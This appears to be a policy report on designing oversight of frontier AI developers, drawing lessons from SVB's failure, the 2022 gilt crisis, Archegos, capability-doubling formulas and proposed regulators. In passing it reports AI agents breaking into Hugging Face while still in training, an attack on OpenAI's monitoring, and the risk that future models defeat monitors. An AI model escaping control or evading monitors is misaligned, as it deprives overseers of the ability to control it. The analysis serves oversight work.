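SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. That was three times the average for its peers (regreport.info, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023), so comparing the totals would have shown that SVB was unusual.

The total was a poor guide to what was wrong. About half of the 31 findings concerned computer systems and information security, such as how staff got access to accounts. Six concerned liquidity, and two of those were urgent. Only one dealt with interest-rate risk, and supervisors issued it less than four months before the bank failed. Managers and examiners can see from a long list of findings that a bank is badly run without learning which problem could close it within days.

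Public data pointed more directly to the danger. SVB's Call Report for the end of 2022 showed $15.5 billion of capital, but SVB had not deducted $15.2 billion of unrealised losses, which would have wiped out almost all of it. A standard public report comparing banks showed that, in both 2021 and 2022, the share of SVB's assets in bonds it intended to hold to maturity was almost six times that of its peers.

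Federal Reserve staff in Washington made this comparison themselves in June 2022, nine months before SVB failed. Their surveillance team named SVB's parent as one of the institutions with the highest unrealised losses and warned that such institutions might have to sell assets at a large loss if depositors left. The data call and peer comparison had worked much as intended.

The team in San Francisco did not change course. It wrote to SVB in August that the bank's large holdings of cash and bonds reduced some of the risk from its rapid growth. Nearly all the bonds had government backing, which protected them from default but not from losing value when interest rates rose. Some of the team wanted an in-depth review of interest-rate risk, but problems with governance and internal audit took priority. The team eventually scheduled the review for May 2023, but the bank closed that March.

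Many banks had large unrealised losses that year, so SVB's losses alone did not prove that it was about to fail. But an extremely high share of SVB's deposits was also uninsured, and supervisors would have had a much clearer warning if they had considered the two together. In January 2023 they proposed lowering SVB's rating for market risk but not for liquidity, and the inspector general found no sign that they had taken the uninsured deposits into account. In February, staff told the Federal Reserve's governors that SVB's unrealised losses had reached 110% of its capital by the previous autumn.

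Horizontal reviews did not fill the gap. SVB took part in one on capital in 2022, and its results were weaker than average. In August, officials who oversaw the large banks discussed unrealised losses on securities, but only for banks in a fuller capital examination. That examination excluded SVB because of its size, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. In January 2023, supervisors began a horizontal review of liquidity that included SVB. Selecting banks by size was a sensible way to limit the work, since larger banks can do more damage, but it understated SVB's importance. An AI regulator that selects companies by revenue could underestimate a company in the same way.

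### Three explanations

The Federal Reserve published a review in April 2023, seven weeks after SVB failed. It blamed SVB's managers and board first, but also faulted supervision and policy changes. A 2018 law led the Federal Reserve to raise the asset threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years. Staff described pressure from above to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. No written policy required this, but the review concluded that the pressure slowed staff down and sometimes led them not to act. In 2021, for example, they dropped a planned enforcement agreement on SVB's technology because they thought policymakers would not support it.

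The inspector general's report, published that September, put more of the blame on how supervisors did their work. The San Francisco staff kept treating SVB as a much smaller bank while it doubled in size. Under a planning model designed for banks with less than $10 billion in assets, the recommended examination time for SVB's liquidity was just 50 hours a year in 2019 and 2020. In 2020 officials cancelled five examinations of SVB because they thought the pandemic would hardly affect its customers. The new team was not fully staffed until August 2022, more than a year after taking over, and it concentrated on SVB's procedures while the bank's finances deteriorated.

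The law firm Davis Polk told its clients that the difference between the two reports was crucial. It pointed out that the inspector general did not blame the failures on a less assertive culture under Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision when the Federal Reserve loosened its rules. The firm concluded that tightening the rules for all large banks would be a serious mistake. It also reported Quarles's defence that he had told examiners to focus on interest rates and liquidity instead of routine administrative matters, and that the 31 findings showed they had not listened.

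The mix of findings gives Quarles some support, but the two reports are closer than Davis Polk suggests. The inspector general did not rule out culture as a cause. Its report describes staff who thought they needed more evidence before lowering a rating, and others who worried about appearing to apply large-bank standards to SVB too early. One person described a constant "tug of war" between the industry and supervisors. The inspector general's report is the better source on what supervisors did, because the inspector general was more independent of them and had more time. But the Federal Reserve's interviews are still evidence of why they hesitated.

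Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, has since commissioned a third explanation from an outside firm, Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* presents the project as a way to find shortcomings in supervision without assigning blame. Bowman described the results so far in testimony published on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), Starling's first interim review found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022 but did not act on them, and that the 2018 law was not to blame. The second review found that staff had taken substantial action but had not solved the problem because the Federal Reserve's board in Washington and its regional banks shared responsibility and authority.

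Starling's conclusion about the law deserves some caution. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned the firm's independence. They wrote that Starling appeared to be deeply connected to Quarles, and that Bowman had voted for the 2019 loosening of the rules as a governor. Campbell (2026) also reported, in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, that the first interim review mostly reassessed three earlier government reviews. The finding about divided authority is easier to accept, because the Federal Reserve's 2023 review described a similar problem. Staff in Washington helped rate SVB and also graded San Francisco's supervision, and for 2022 they gave its work on large banks the top grade, "Strong".

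These mild ratings have a possible analogy in AI. In its public report, Anthropic described the speed-up in its research as "not yet" a factor of two when its private estimate was just below that.

### Outside the perimeter

In September 2022 the Bank of England had to rescue the British government bond market from trouble that began largely outside its perimeter, meaning the firms and activities it may oversee. The Bank supervises banks and insurers, but the trouble involved pension schemes, which answer to the Pensions Regulator, and the companies that manage their investments, which answer to the Financial Conduct Authority. Many of the funds were based in Ireland or Luxembourg.

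Many British pension schemes have promised to pay fixed pensions for decades. The cost of those promises in today's money rises when long-term interest rates fall, so schemes buy long-dated government bonds, called gilts, whose price also rises when rates fall. Some schemes could not afford all the gilts they needed, so they invested through funds that borrowed, a strategy called liability-driven investment. These funds buy gilts, pledge them to a bank in return for a loan, and use the loan to buy more gilts.

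Suppose a fund has £100 million of its clients' money, borrows £200 million and buys £300 million of very long-dated gilts. If long-term interest rates rise by one percentage point, the gilts might lose about a fifth of their value, or £60 million. The fund still owes £200 million, so its clients' share falls from £100 million to £40 million. Its lenders ask for more security, and the fund has only days to collect cash from its clients or sell gilts.

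On September 23, 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts that it would have to borrow to pay for. Over the next few days the interest rate on 30-year gilts, which are British government bonds, rose by more than a percentage point. Funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down and forced them to sell more. On September 28 the Bank of England announced that it would buy gilts, and by the middle of October it had bought £19.3 billion of them. Most of the pension schemes were not in danger of running out of money, because higher interest rates had also reduced the present value of the pensions they owed. The problem was that schemes could not send cash to the funds fast enough, especially small schemes that shared a fund with many others.

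The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, had considered this danger in 2018, when it examined borrowing outside the banks. It judged that pension funds and other investors could meet demands for cash if interest rates rose by one percentage point, and it called for better monitoring. The 2022 shock was larger, and the Bank lacked regular, detailed data on how much the funds had borrowed and how quickly their clients could pay. It could question the banks that made the loans, but no single bank knew how many other funds would be selling gilts on the same day.

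In June 2023 the Bank launched an exercise that crossed these boundaries, the system-wide exploratory scenario. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and fund managers, many of which the Bank did not supervise. The Bank gave them all the same imaginary ten-day market shock and asked what each would sell, borrow or demand from others. It combined the answers, told the firms how the others' reactions would affect the market, and asked them again.

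The Bank reported the results in November 2024. Liability-driven funds were much better prepared than in 2022, partly because regulators had since told them to hold enough money to survive a rise of at least 2.5 percentage points. The Bank also found that some firms were counting on loans that their banks did not plan to make. Each firm's plan could look reasonable on its own, so the Bank could find the mismatch only by asking both borrowers and lenders.

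Regulators also missed the size of the bets that Archegos Capital Management had made before it collapsed in March 2021, because nobody had added them up. Archegos managed the fortune of investor Bill Hwang and, as a family's private investment office, did not have to register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as an investment adviser. It bet heavily on a few companies' shares through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client any gains on the shares and collects any losses. The banks usually held the shares, so Archegos did not appear in public lists of large shareholders. Each bank knew what Archegos owed it but not how much the firm had bet through the others, and Archegos lied to some of them about its other positions. When the shares fell, Archegos could not pay, and the banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. A regulator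 with every bank's figures could have calculated the total, but US rules requiring dealers to report such swaps centrally did not take effect until that November.

A regulatory boundary can also split a single corporate group. Before the 2008 crisis, OCC examiners oversaw a national bank while securities regulators oversaw the same group's trading firm. Williams testified that the same traders sometimes recorded deals in both. If a group recorded a risky trade in one company and the offsetting trade in the other, neither regulator could fully understand the risk. The securities regulators generally did not share information with the OCC.

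The SEC also supervised five investment banking groups between 2005 and 2008, but only because they had volunteered. Its staff thought that with so few firms, they didn't need an overall strategy or a written plan for each firm. By the time of the testimony, Lehman Brothers had failed, other banks had bought Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies. The SEC's lack of planning can't be blamed for all of this, but an AI regulator overseeing about five companies might be tempted to skip the same planning.

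The AI counterpart to the pension funds and Archegos is a foreign developer that releases a powerful model's weights for anyone to download. American officials could test the model, but they would have no practical way to inspect the company or find out who was running copies.

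## How fast must the picture be refreshed?

Silicon Valley Bank closed two months before a planned review of its interest-rate risk, and an AI regulator could also review a risk too late. It could also publish an accurate finding about a developer's best model when the developer already has a better one.

### How quickly a finding goes out of date

If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months and a finding reaches officials *L* months after data collection, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. For example, if it doubles every six months and the finding takes three months to arrive, it grows by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

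METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks suits this calculation because it has grown fairly steadily. METR found that an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fitted the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

Progress has probably sped up since. In November, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. If the seven-month doubling time shortened in proportion, it would now be about 3.5 months, with a range of 2.3 to 5.4. This conversion is rough, because METR studied only one company and used a different index, and progress before October 2025 may already have been faster than the seven-month trend.

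| Doubling time | Growth in 2 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend for 2019 to 2025) | 1.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 5.4 months (progress 1.3 times as fast) | 1.3 times | 4.7 times |
| 3.5 months (twice as fast) | 1.5 times | 10.8 times |
| 2.3 months (three times as fast) | 1.8 times | 35 times |

METR published its pilot at four companies about two months after it stopped collecting evidence. Findings that old are still useful at any of these growth rates. After a year, growth could be anywhere from 3.3-fold to 35-fold, so officials who don't know the true doubling time are much safer with a short delay between evidence and publication.

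A finding also keeps ageing until the next review's results arrive, when its age is the original delay plus the interval between reviews. By December 5, METR's evidence on the four companies was almost nine months old, enough for the time horizon to have grown 2.4 times at the old pace or 5.6 times at the faster one. The same formula can set a limit on the data's age. If officials will accept growth of 1.5 times before they look again, their data should never be more than about four months old with a seven-month doubling time, or two months old with a 3.5-month one.

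Officials who see only released models are further behind than these figures suggest. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The wider acceleration appears only when Anthropic's internal models are included. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a regulator that tests only released models should add three months to *L*.

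### How sure is the doubling time?

Analysts know the growth rate of models' time horizons better than they know any one model's time horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, counting people's failed attempts at METR's tasks raised the time horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changed the doubling time, and the staleness formula needs only the doubling time. One possible bias remains untested. If METR hired stronger people for its harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it is.

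The long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated how long the others take. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

Estimates for single models are much less certain. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, a gap equal to about a year's growth at a 3.5-month doubling time. A larger set of tasks later cut the upper limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Even so, a regulator that repeated the test monthly could not tell two months of growth from chance. It would do better to test each important new model carefully and use simpler counts for its monthly figures.

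Forecasts can go out of date even faster than measurements. On January 14, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

Naam, however, points out that by OpenAI's own figures, the length of real work its models could do grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If real work is the better guide, a review stays useful for longer. But the dangers that most worry regulators include hacking, where success is easy to check, as it is in METR's tests, so it is safer to plan for the faster rate. Fithian's analysis found that multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not represent the same gain in ability each time, so officials can use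 the formula to decide when to look again, but not to judge how much more dangerous a model has become.

### A year's programme for six developers

The table below sets out a year for a regulator overseeing six developers. The last column assumes a doubling time of 3.5 months, with the result for seven months in brackets.

| Tool | Timing | What officials would learn | Greatest age of the data | Growth in capability by then |
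|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly indicators | Ten days after each month ends | Counts from developers' logs, such as unauthorised access by agents and new internal models | 1.3 months | 1.3 times (1.1) |
| Quarterly data call | 30 days after each quarter ends | Computing power, automation of research and test scores | 4 months | 2.2 times (1.5) |
| First thematic review | Visits from February to April, findings by the end of June | Whether monitoring and permissions for internal agents work | 14 months, if repeated yearly | 16 times (4) |
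| Second thematic review | Visits from August to October, findings by the end of December | How much research AI agents do, and who checks it | 14 months, if repeated yearly | 16 times (4) |
| Unscheduled reviews | Within days of an incident or a jump in a test | Whether other developers have the same problem | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |

Developers could send some of the monthly counts automatically. The January and July data calls would arrive just before the visits begin, so officials could use them to decide which teams and records to examine.

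A thematic review would be useless as a guide to capabilities by the end of its life, but its findings about controls would last longer. If one research team's agents run outside the monitoring system, that stays true until the company fixes it. Whether a control is strong enough, however, depends on the model it has to contain. METR thought in spring that defeating companies' monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, but that may not be true of their successors. Officials should therefore record which model each judgment refers to and revisit the judgment when the monthly list contains a stronger one.

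Two thematic reviews a year would be demanding but feasible. METR carried out two exercises in 2026, although the second covered only one company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out methods for studying both topics in the table. At the staffing rate of the second exercise, 15 people could visit six developers at once. Two eleven-week reviews would take them 22 weeks, leaving the rest of the year to write up findings, question developers about their filings and carry out unscheduled reviews.

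After an incident at one developer, the regulator should question the other five. Anthropic voluntarily searched its own records after the Hugging Face incident, but a regulator could have required the same search of every developer within days.

A company's own warning thresholds could also start a review. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold Anthropic adopted in July for "dramatic acceleration". It is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and the extra speed plausibly comes from AI. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for a planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's study or seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already met it.

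That disagreement is a reason to set the regulator's trigger lower than the company's. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. A trigger at 1.5 would have started a review in September, leaving time to examine the company's precautions before it reached its own threshold.

### False alarms and misses

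An early-warning indicator is a figure that tends to change before a problem occurs. Officials are alerted when the figure crosses a threshold they have chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms.

Bank regulators watch the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the total borrowing of households and businesses as a percentage of yearly economic output, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. If borrowing is 160% of output and the trend is 150%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The Basel Committee's guide suggests that regulators start requiring banks to hold extra capital when the gap passes 2 points, and raise the requirement to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets by the time it reaches 10. The Committee chose this measure because the gap had tended to widen in the years before banking crises.

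The gap can raise false alarms. It can rise because of healthy growth in the financial system as well as a dangerous lending boom, and it can rise even when borrowing hasn't increased. If borrowing is 150% of output and output shrinks by 4%, the ratio rises to 156%. The gap may then signal danger in the middle of a recession, when regulators want banks to keep lending.

It also misses dangers that do not come from lending to households and businesses. Silicon Valley Bank lost money on government-backed bonds, and the funds that got into trouble in Britain in 2022 were borrowing for pension schemes, which count as part of the financial sector. Regulators therefore treat the gap as a starting point for a decision that they must explain in public, an approach the Basel Committee calls guided discretion.

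An AI regulator could set an alarm to go off whenever a developer's score on a common test rises by more than a fixed number of points in a quarter. In an invented example, suppose the regulator collects 100 quarterly results from six developers over about four years and later learns that a serious problem was developing in ten of those cases.

| Alarm sounds when the score rises by more than | Serious problems caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 quiet quarters | Alarms per year |
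|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 9 | 36 | About 11 |
| 10 points | 7 | 18 | 6 |
| 20 points | 4 | 5 | About 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 20 points to 10 catches three more problems and adds 13 false alarms, or about four per additional problem. Lowering it again to 5 catches two more and adds 18 false alarms, or nine per additional problem. The lowest threshold is therefore worth choosing only if missing a serious problem would be worse than doing nine unnecessary reviews.

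Nine reviews the size of the attack on OpenAI's monitoring, which took two people three weeks, would take 54 person-weeks, or about one official's working year. For frontier AI, catching a developer whose agents are breaking into other organisations' systems is probably worth that time. The regulator could reduce the work by starting with a phone call and a request for logs, and sending people only if the answers are unsatisfactory.

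Too many false alarms may also lead staff to stop taking alarms seriously. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did not change course after a warning from Washington that covered several institutions. A new AI regulator would also have no record of past disasters from which to calculate a table like this one. It should start with a low threshold and raise it only after seeing which alarms were worth answering.

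### A warning system for the whole sector

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a warning system for the models that developers use internally. "Macro-prudential" is a term for bank regulation that aims to protect the whole financial system. Companies, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to expert groups that have already agreed on response plans. Each model would also get three scores, and worse scores would bring stricter controls.

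Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved. It is C × A × R, where C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach (the share of systems and users it could affect). Mehta scores A and R from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the sector.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours is the sum of h × ι × α across all groups of testers, where h is the hours worked, ι is the group's independence and α is its access to the model. The Alignment Robustness Score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently a model keeps to its safety rules under pressure and in unfamiliar situations. Mehta describes what the score should combine but gives no formula.

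Mehta works through the scores for an imaginary research agent, using illustrative thresholds.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | 3 × 10^26 operations × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25 |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | Company's testers: 1,200 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 360. Contractors: 400 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 196. Government institute: 80 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 32 | 588 | At least 1,000 in the strictest tier |
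| Alignment Robustness Score | Score on a standing set of tests | 0.62 | At least 0.75 in the strictest tier |

The model fails all three. With the best single guesses for autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15), its compute-at-risk would be 3.15 × 10^25, below the strictest tier. But the company disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so Mehta uses the upper end of each range. This rule is sensible because a company that hides information gets a worse score.

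The result on red-team hours depends on the weights. Raising the independence weight for the company's own testers from 0.3 to 0.65 would lift the total to 1,008, and the model would pass with no more testing. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, and there is no evidence yet for choosing 0.3 over 0.65. The company could also pass by adding about 1,370 hours of testing by its own staff, or 412 hours by a fully independent team with full access. Mehta would discount hours spent repeating earlier tests, but an official would have to judge what counts as a repeat.

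Multiplying the factors in compute-at-risk can also hide a dangerous model. Suppose a second model used 3 × 10^27 training operations, ten times as many as Mehta's example, and had the highest possible autonomy, but was kept in a sealed test environment with a reach of 0.01. It would score 3 × 10^25, slightly less than the best guess for Mehta's example. If it escaped and its reach rose to 0.15, its score would be 15 times higher. A low planned reach offers little reassurance, because OpenAI's agents were still in training and testing when they got out.

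Mehta anticipates this problem and would set a minimum reach for any highly capable model, but doesn't say what that minimum should be. A minimum of 0.01 would leave the second model outside the strictest tier, while 0.02 would put it inside. A regulator would be safer considering the three factors separately and responding when any one is very high.

The fourth measure, the Capability Surge Index, covers the whole sector. It measures how fast the leading developers' combined compute-at-risk is rising over a window of weeks to a few quarters, and serves the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap in banking regulation. When the index rises, officials would have to decide publicly whether to tighten controls on every leading developer.

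Mehta measures each developer's autonomy relative to the best developer's, which weakens this index. If every developer's agents became twice as autonomous in the same quarter, A would not change, so the index could stay flat during the kind of sector-wide surge it is supposed to detect. Measuring autonomy on a fixed scale would solve this problem. Mehta also adds two faster signals, the slope of scores on standard agent tests and developers crossing thresholds they declared in advance, which would probably give more useful warning than the index.

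Mehta would also relax controls when progress slows, partly because rules that can be loosened are more likely to survive a change of government. The comparison with banking is weak here because the danger from a credit boom shrinks as borrowers repay or default, while a dangerous model remains just as capable when its successors stop improving. Officials could reasonably carry out fewer reviews in a year of slow progress, but they should keep the safeguards on existing models.

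Mehta accepts that the scores might seem more rigorous than they are and proposes testing them in exercises, such as a staged theft from a developer's internal agent or a simulated surge at several companies. Officials would measure how quickly they sorted the reports and how soon developers put fixes in place. Until someone has run those exercises, the scores should not trigger controls automatically.

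Another of Mehta's ideas needs no weights. The clearinghouse would raise an alarm if the same kind of jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, worked on models from two or more developers within one reporting period, or if several developers crossed a danger threshold at about the same time. Officials would also track what developers have in common, such as cloud providers, software tools and training data, because a flaw in any of these could affect them all at once. A regulator could start counting such coincidences with the first month's reports.

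## Who should collect the information, and how can it be kept safe?

After a year of monthly counts, quarterly forms and thematic reviews, the office collecting this information would know more about the leading AI developers than any of them knows about its rivals. It would need legal power to demand answers, staff who could evaluate them, and enough independence from the companies to act on what it learned, and no American body has all three today.

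| Candidate | Legal power | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, as it stands | None, since developers volunteer | Already tests unreleased models | Part of government, but relies on companies' goodwill | Already working |
| New regulator in the Commerce Department | Strong, if Congress passes a bill | Would have to hire or absorb CAISI's staff | Would answer to a political appointee | Perhaps 18 months after a law passes |
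| Financial regulator | Strong over banks, weak over AI developers | Knows how to examine companies, but not AI models | Used to supervising richer firms | New York's office is already registering developers |
| Industry body like FINRA | Little until a law makes membership compulsory | Could pay industry salaries | Weak, because the companies would fund it | Quick, if a few companies agree |
| Licensed or nonprofit evaluators | None of their own | Strong, but few people | Depends on who chooses and pays them | A few already work inside companies, but a full market would take years |

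### Building on the institute that exists

CAISI already exists, but it cannot compel companies to share information. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, which a House committee advanced on June 25, would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state AI laws would make it harmful on balance.

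OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes expanding CAISI in stages. Congress would first give it money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough skilled staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend precautions but could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine internal deployment, monitoring and progress towards fully automated AI research.

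OpenAI would have to obey these rules, and its plan for periodic assessments goes beyond what California or New York requires. The deadline is the weak point, because companies could release their models if CAISI had too few testers to finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly objected that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI could keep pace with every new model. It also questioned the plan to build a pool of private assessors from scratch. With roughly five frontier labs, government staff might do the work faster and more independently.

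OpenAI would also limit incident reports to deployed models. That limit would seem to exclude its own agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, since those agents were still in training and testing.

### Three bills for a new regulator

Congress is considering three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on private verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and public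 deployment.

The US government already stops some AI releases without a statute. According to ARI, the Trump administration does so regularly, on criteria it has not specified. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalising that approach. Officials therefore already have some power over releases, but they do not routinely receive comparable information on which to base their decisions.

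Rep. Trahan's bill has changed a good deal since the summer. According to her office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the July version based its higher tiers of duties on how much a company and its affiliates had spent on AI over 36 months. A spending test would avoid the gap left by California's revenue test. ARI objected that the July bill would have overridden state laws at once, while the private verifiers replacing them would have taken years to set up. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

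*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong essay on the July version, notes that the commerce secretary would have appointed the new office's head without any set process, whereas other under secretaries of commerce need the president's nomination and the Senate's approval. The difference seems to have been a drafting accident, but an official whom the secretary alone can appoint, and presumably dismiss, is badly placed to publish a finding that embarrasses the administration.

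SAFE would do the most for sector-wide visibility because the same government staff would examine every company and see models that never reach the public. Under the other two bills, the regulator would have to make several private verifiers use the same scope and definitions before it could compare their results.

SAFE's drawback is that most of its measures would wait 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. In that time, capabilities would grow about 35-fold if they double every 3.5 months, or six-fold if they double every seven. Writing safety standards may well take 18 months, but counting unreleased models and unauthorised access does not, so Congress could let the regulator start the data call at once. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills, because the current Congress ends in early January.

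### A bank regulator

Bank regulators already know how to write a form that thousands of firms can follow, challenge a firm's answers, and defend a finding. New York has in effect chosen to rely on bank regulators by putting its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services. Federal bank regulators have no authority over AI developers, but they could learn something by asking banks about the models they use.

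They also lack people who can judge whether a model is performing at its full ability in a test, and the Federal Reserve would find it no easier to hire them than the Commerce Department would. It would be simpler to lend a new AI regulator a few experienced examiners for its first year, when it has to write its forms and plan its first review.

### The brokers' model and hired evaluators

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by its members, that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities.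 Participation would be voluntary at first, and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind.

A private body like FINRA could offer salaries closer to the industry's, and the companies could set it up without waiting for Congress. But FINRA is independent partly because it oversees more than 3,000 firms, so losing any one of them would hardly affect its budget. If six developers split the cost of a new body equally, each would supply a sixth of the money, and one developer's threat to leave would be serious unless a law made the fees compulsory.

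In the Council's article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare industry funding to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 crisis. They want the work of defining "safe" and "tested" to be funded only from outside the industry, but would let companies pay for shared testing tools. That is a sensible division, although the choice of tools also affects scores. They also note that public governors hold a majority on FINRA's board, but critics still worry that those governors will drift towards the industry's view.

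Licensed evaluators raise the same question of who pays. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, so auditors that companies choose and pay may be in place before any regulator is. These auditors may do honest work, but each will probably use its own methods and see only one company.

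ARI has the most careful plan for bringing in private evaluators later. The government would conduct every examination at first. Once a risk area had enough qualified verifiers, each developer would face two examinations in that area, one by the government and one by a verifier the developer chose. In the final phase, two verifiers would examine each developer, one of them assigned by the government, and officials would still do some of the work. Only the government would judge whether a safety framework was adequate. Any significant difference between two examinations would prompt a review.

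ARI expects the government to run short of examiners' time before it runs short of skill. Examining six developers in five fields of risk would take 30 examinations per round, which is heavy but possible. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer. A verifier whose only clients were these six developers would get at least a sixth of its revenue from one of them, so a cap below that would work only if verifiers had other clients.

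Congress should give one government regulator the power to compel answers, place CAISI's testers inside it or under contract to it, and bring in outside evaluators to help. Until a law passes, CAISI could ask the five developers that already have agreements with it to try the monthly counts voluntarily.

### How many examiners?

In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people to each of the largest banks. The total number of officials was larger because specialists supported these teams and the OCC kept its own examiners at many of the same banking groups.

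Six AI developers would need 90 to 120 people at that rate. Fewer would probably be enough, because the biggest banks employ hundreds of thousands of people in dozens of countries, while AI developers employ a few thousand. Six people per company, as many as METR has inside Anthropic, seems a reasonable start. The other figures below are also rough estimates, except for the 15 reviewers, a number based on METR's staffing rate.

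| Task | Staff |
|---|---|
| Six company teams of six people | 36 |
| Thematic reviews | 15 |
| Testing models on common tasks | 20 |
| Monthly counts and quarterly forms | 6 |
| Information security | 10 |
| Lawyers and managers | 8 |
| Total | 95 |

If each person costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, 95 people would cost $38 million a year. Teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would raise the total to between 149 and 179 people, or about $60 million to $72 million a year. Both totals fit within the $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act, but testing also needs a lot of computing power.

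Regulators may find it harder to recruit staff than to secure funding. OpenAI suggests using the special hiring rules that Congress created for its semiconductor programme, and ARI suggests using the pay scales of a national laboratory. OpenAI also proposes temporary "tours of duty" for AI researchers, who would bring current knowledge and, in many cases, expect to return to their previous work.

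### When examiners come to think like the company

Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to serve the firms it oversees, and jobs at those firms can lead to it. Since 2005, a federal law has barred senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave their agency, from working for a bank they examined, though they can join its competitors at once. The rule did not prevent a leak in 2014, when a New York Fed employee passed confidential documents to a former colleague who had moved to Goldman Sachs. Goldman paid New York's bank regulator $50 million over the leak the following year.

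Laws can less easily prevent regulators from adopting the outlook of the firms they supervise. In 2009, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study its supervision before the financial crisis. Beim described a culture of deference to banks in which staff hesitated to speak up. Three years later Carmen Segarra, an examiner there, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed rejected Segarra's account, but the recordings suggest that the problem persisted after Beim identified it.

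A regulator's priorities may affect its judgment more than its staff's hopes of industry jobs. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, so their ratings of the same bank can be compared. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The prospect of industry jobs did not explain the difference, but state officials seemed to give more weight to the local economy. An AI regulator told to keep the United States ahead of China might be similarly lenient toward the country's most advanced developer, even if none of its staff wanted a job there.

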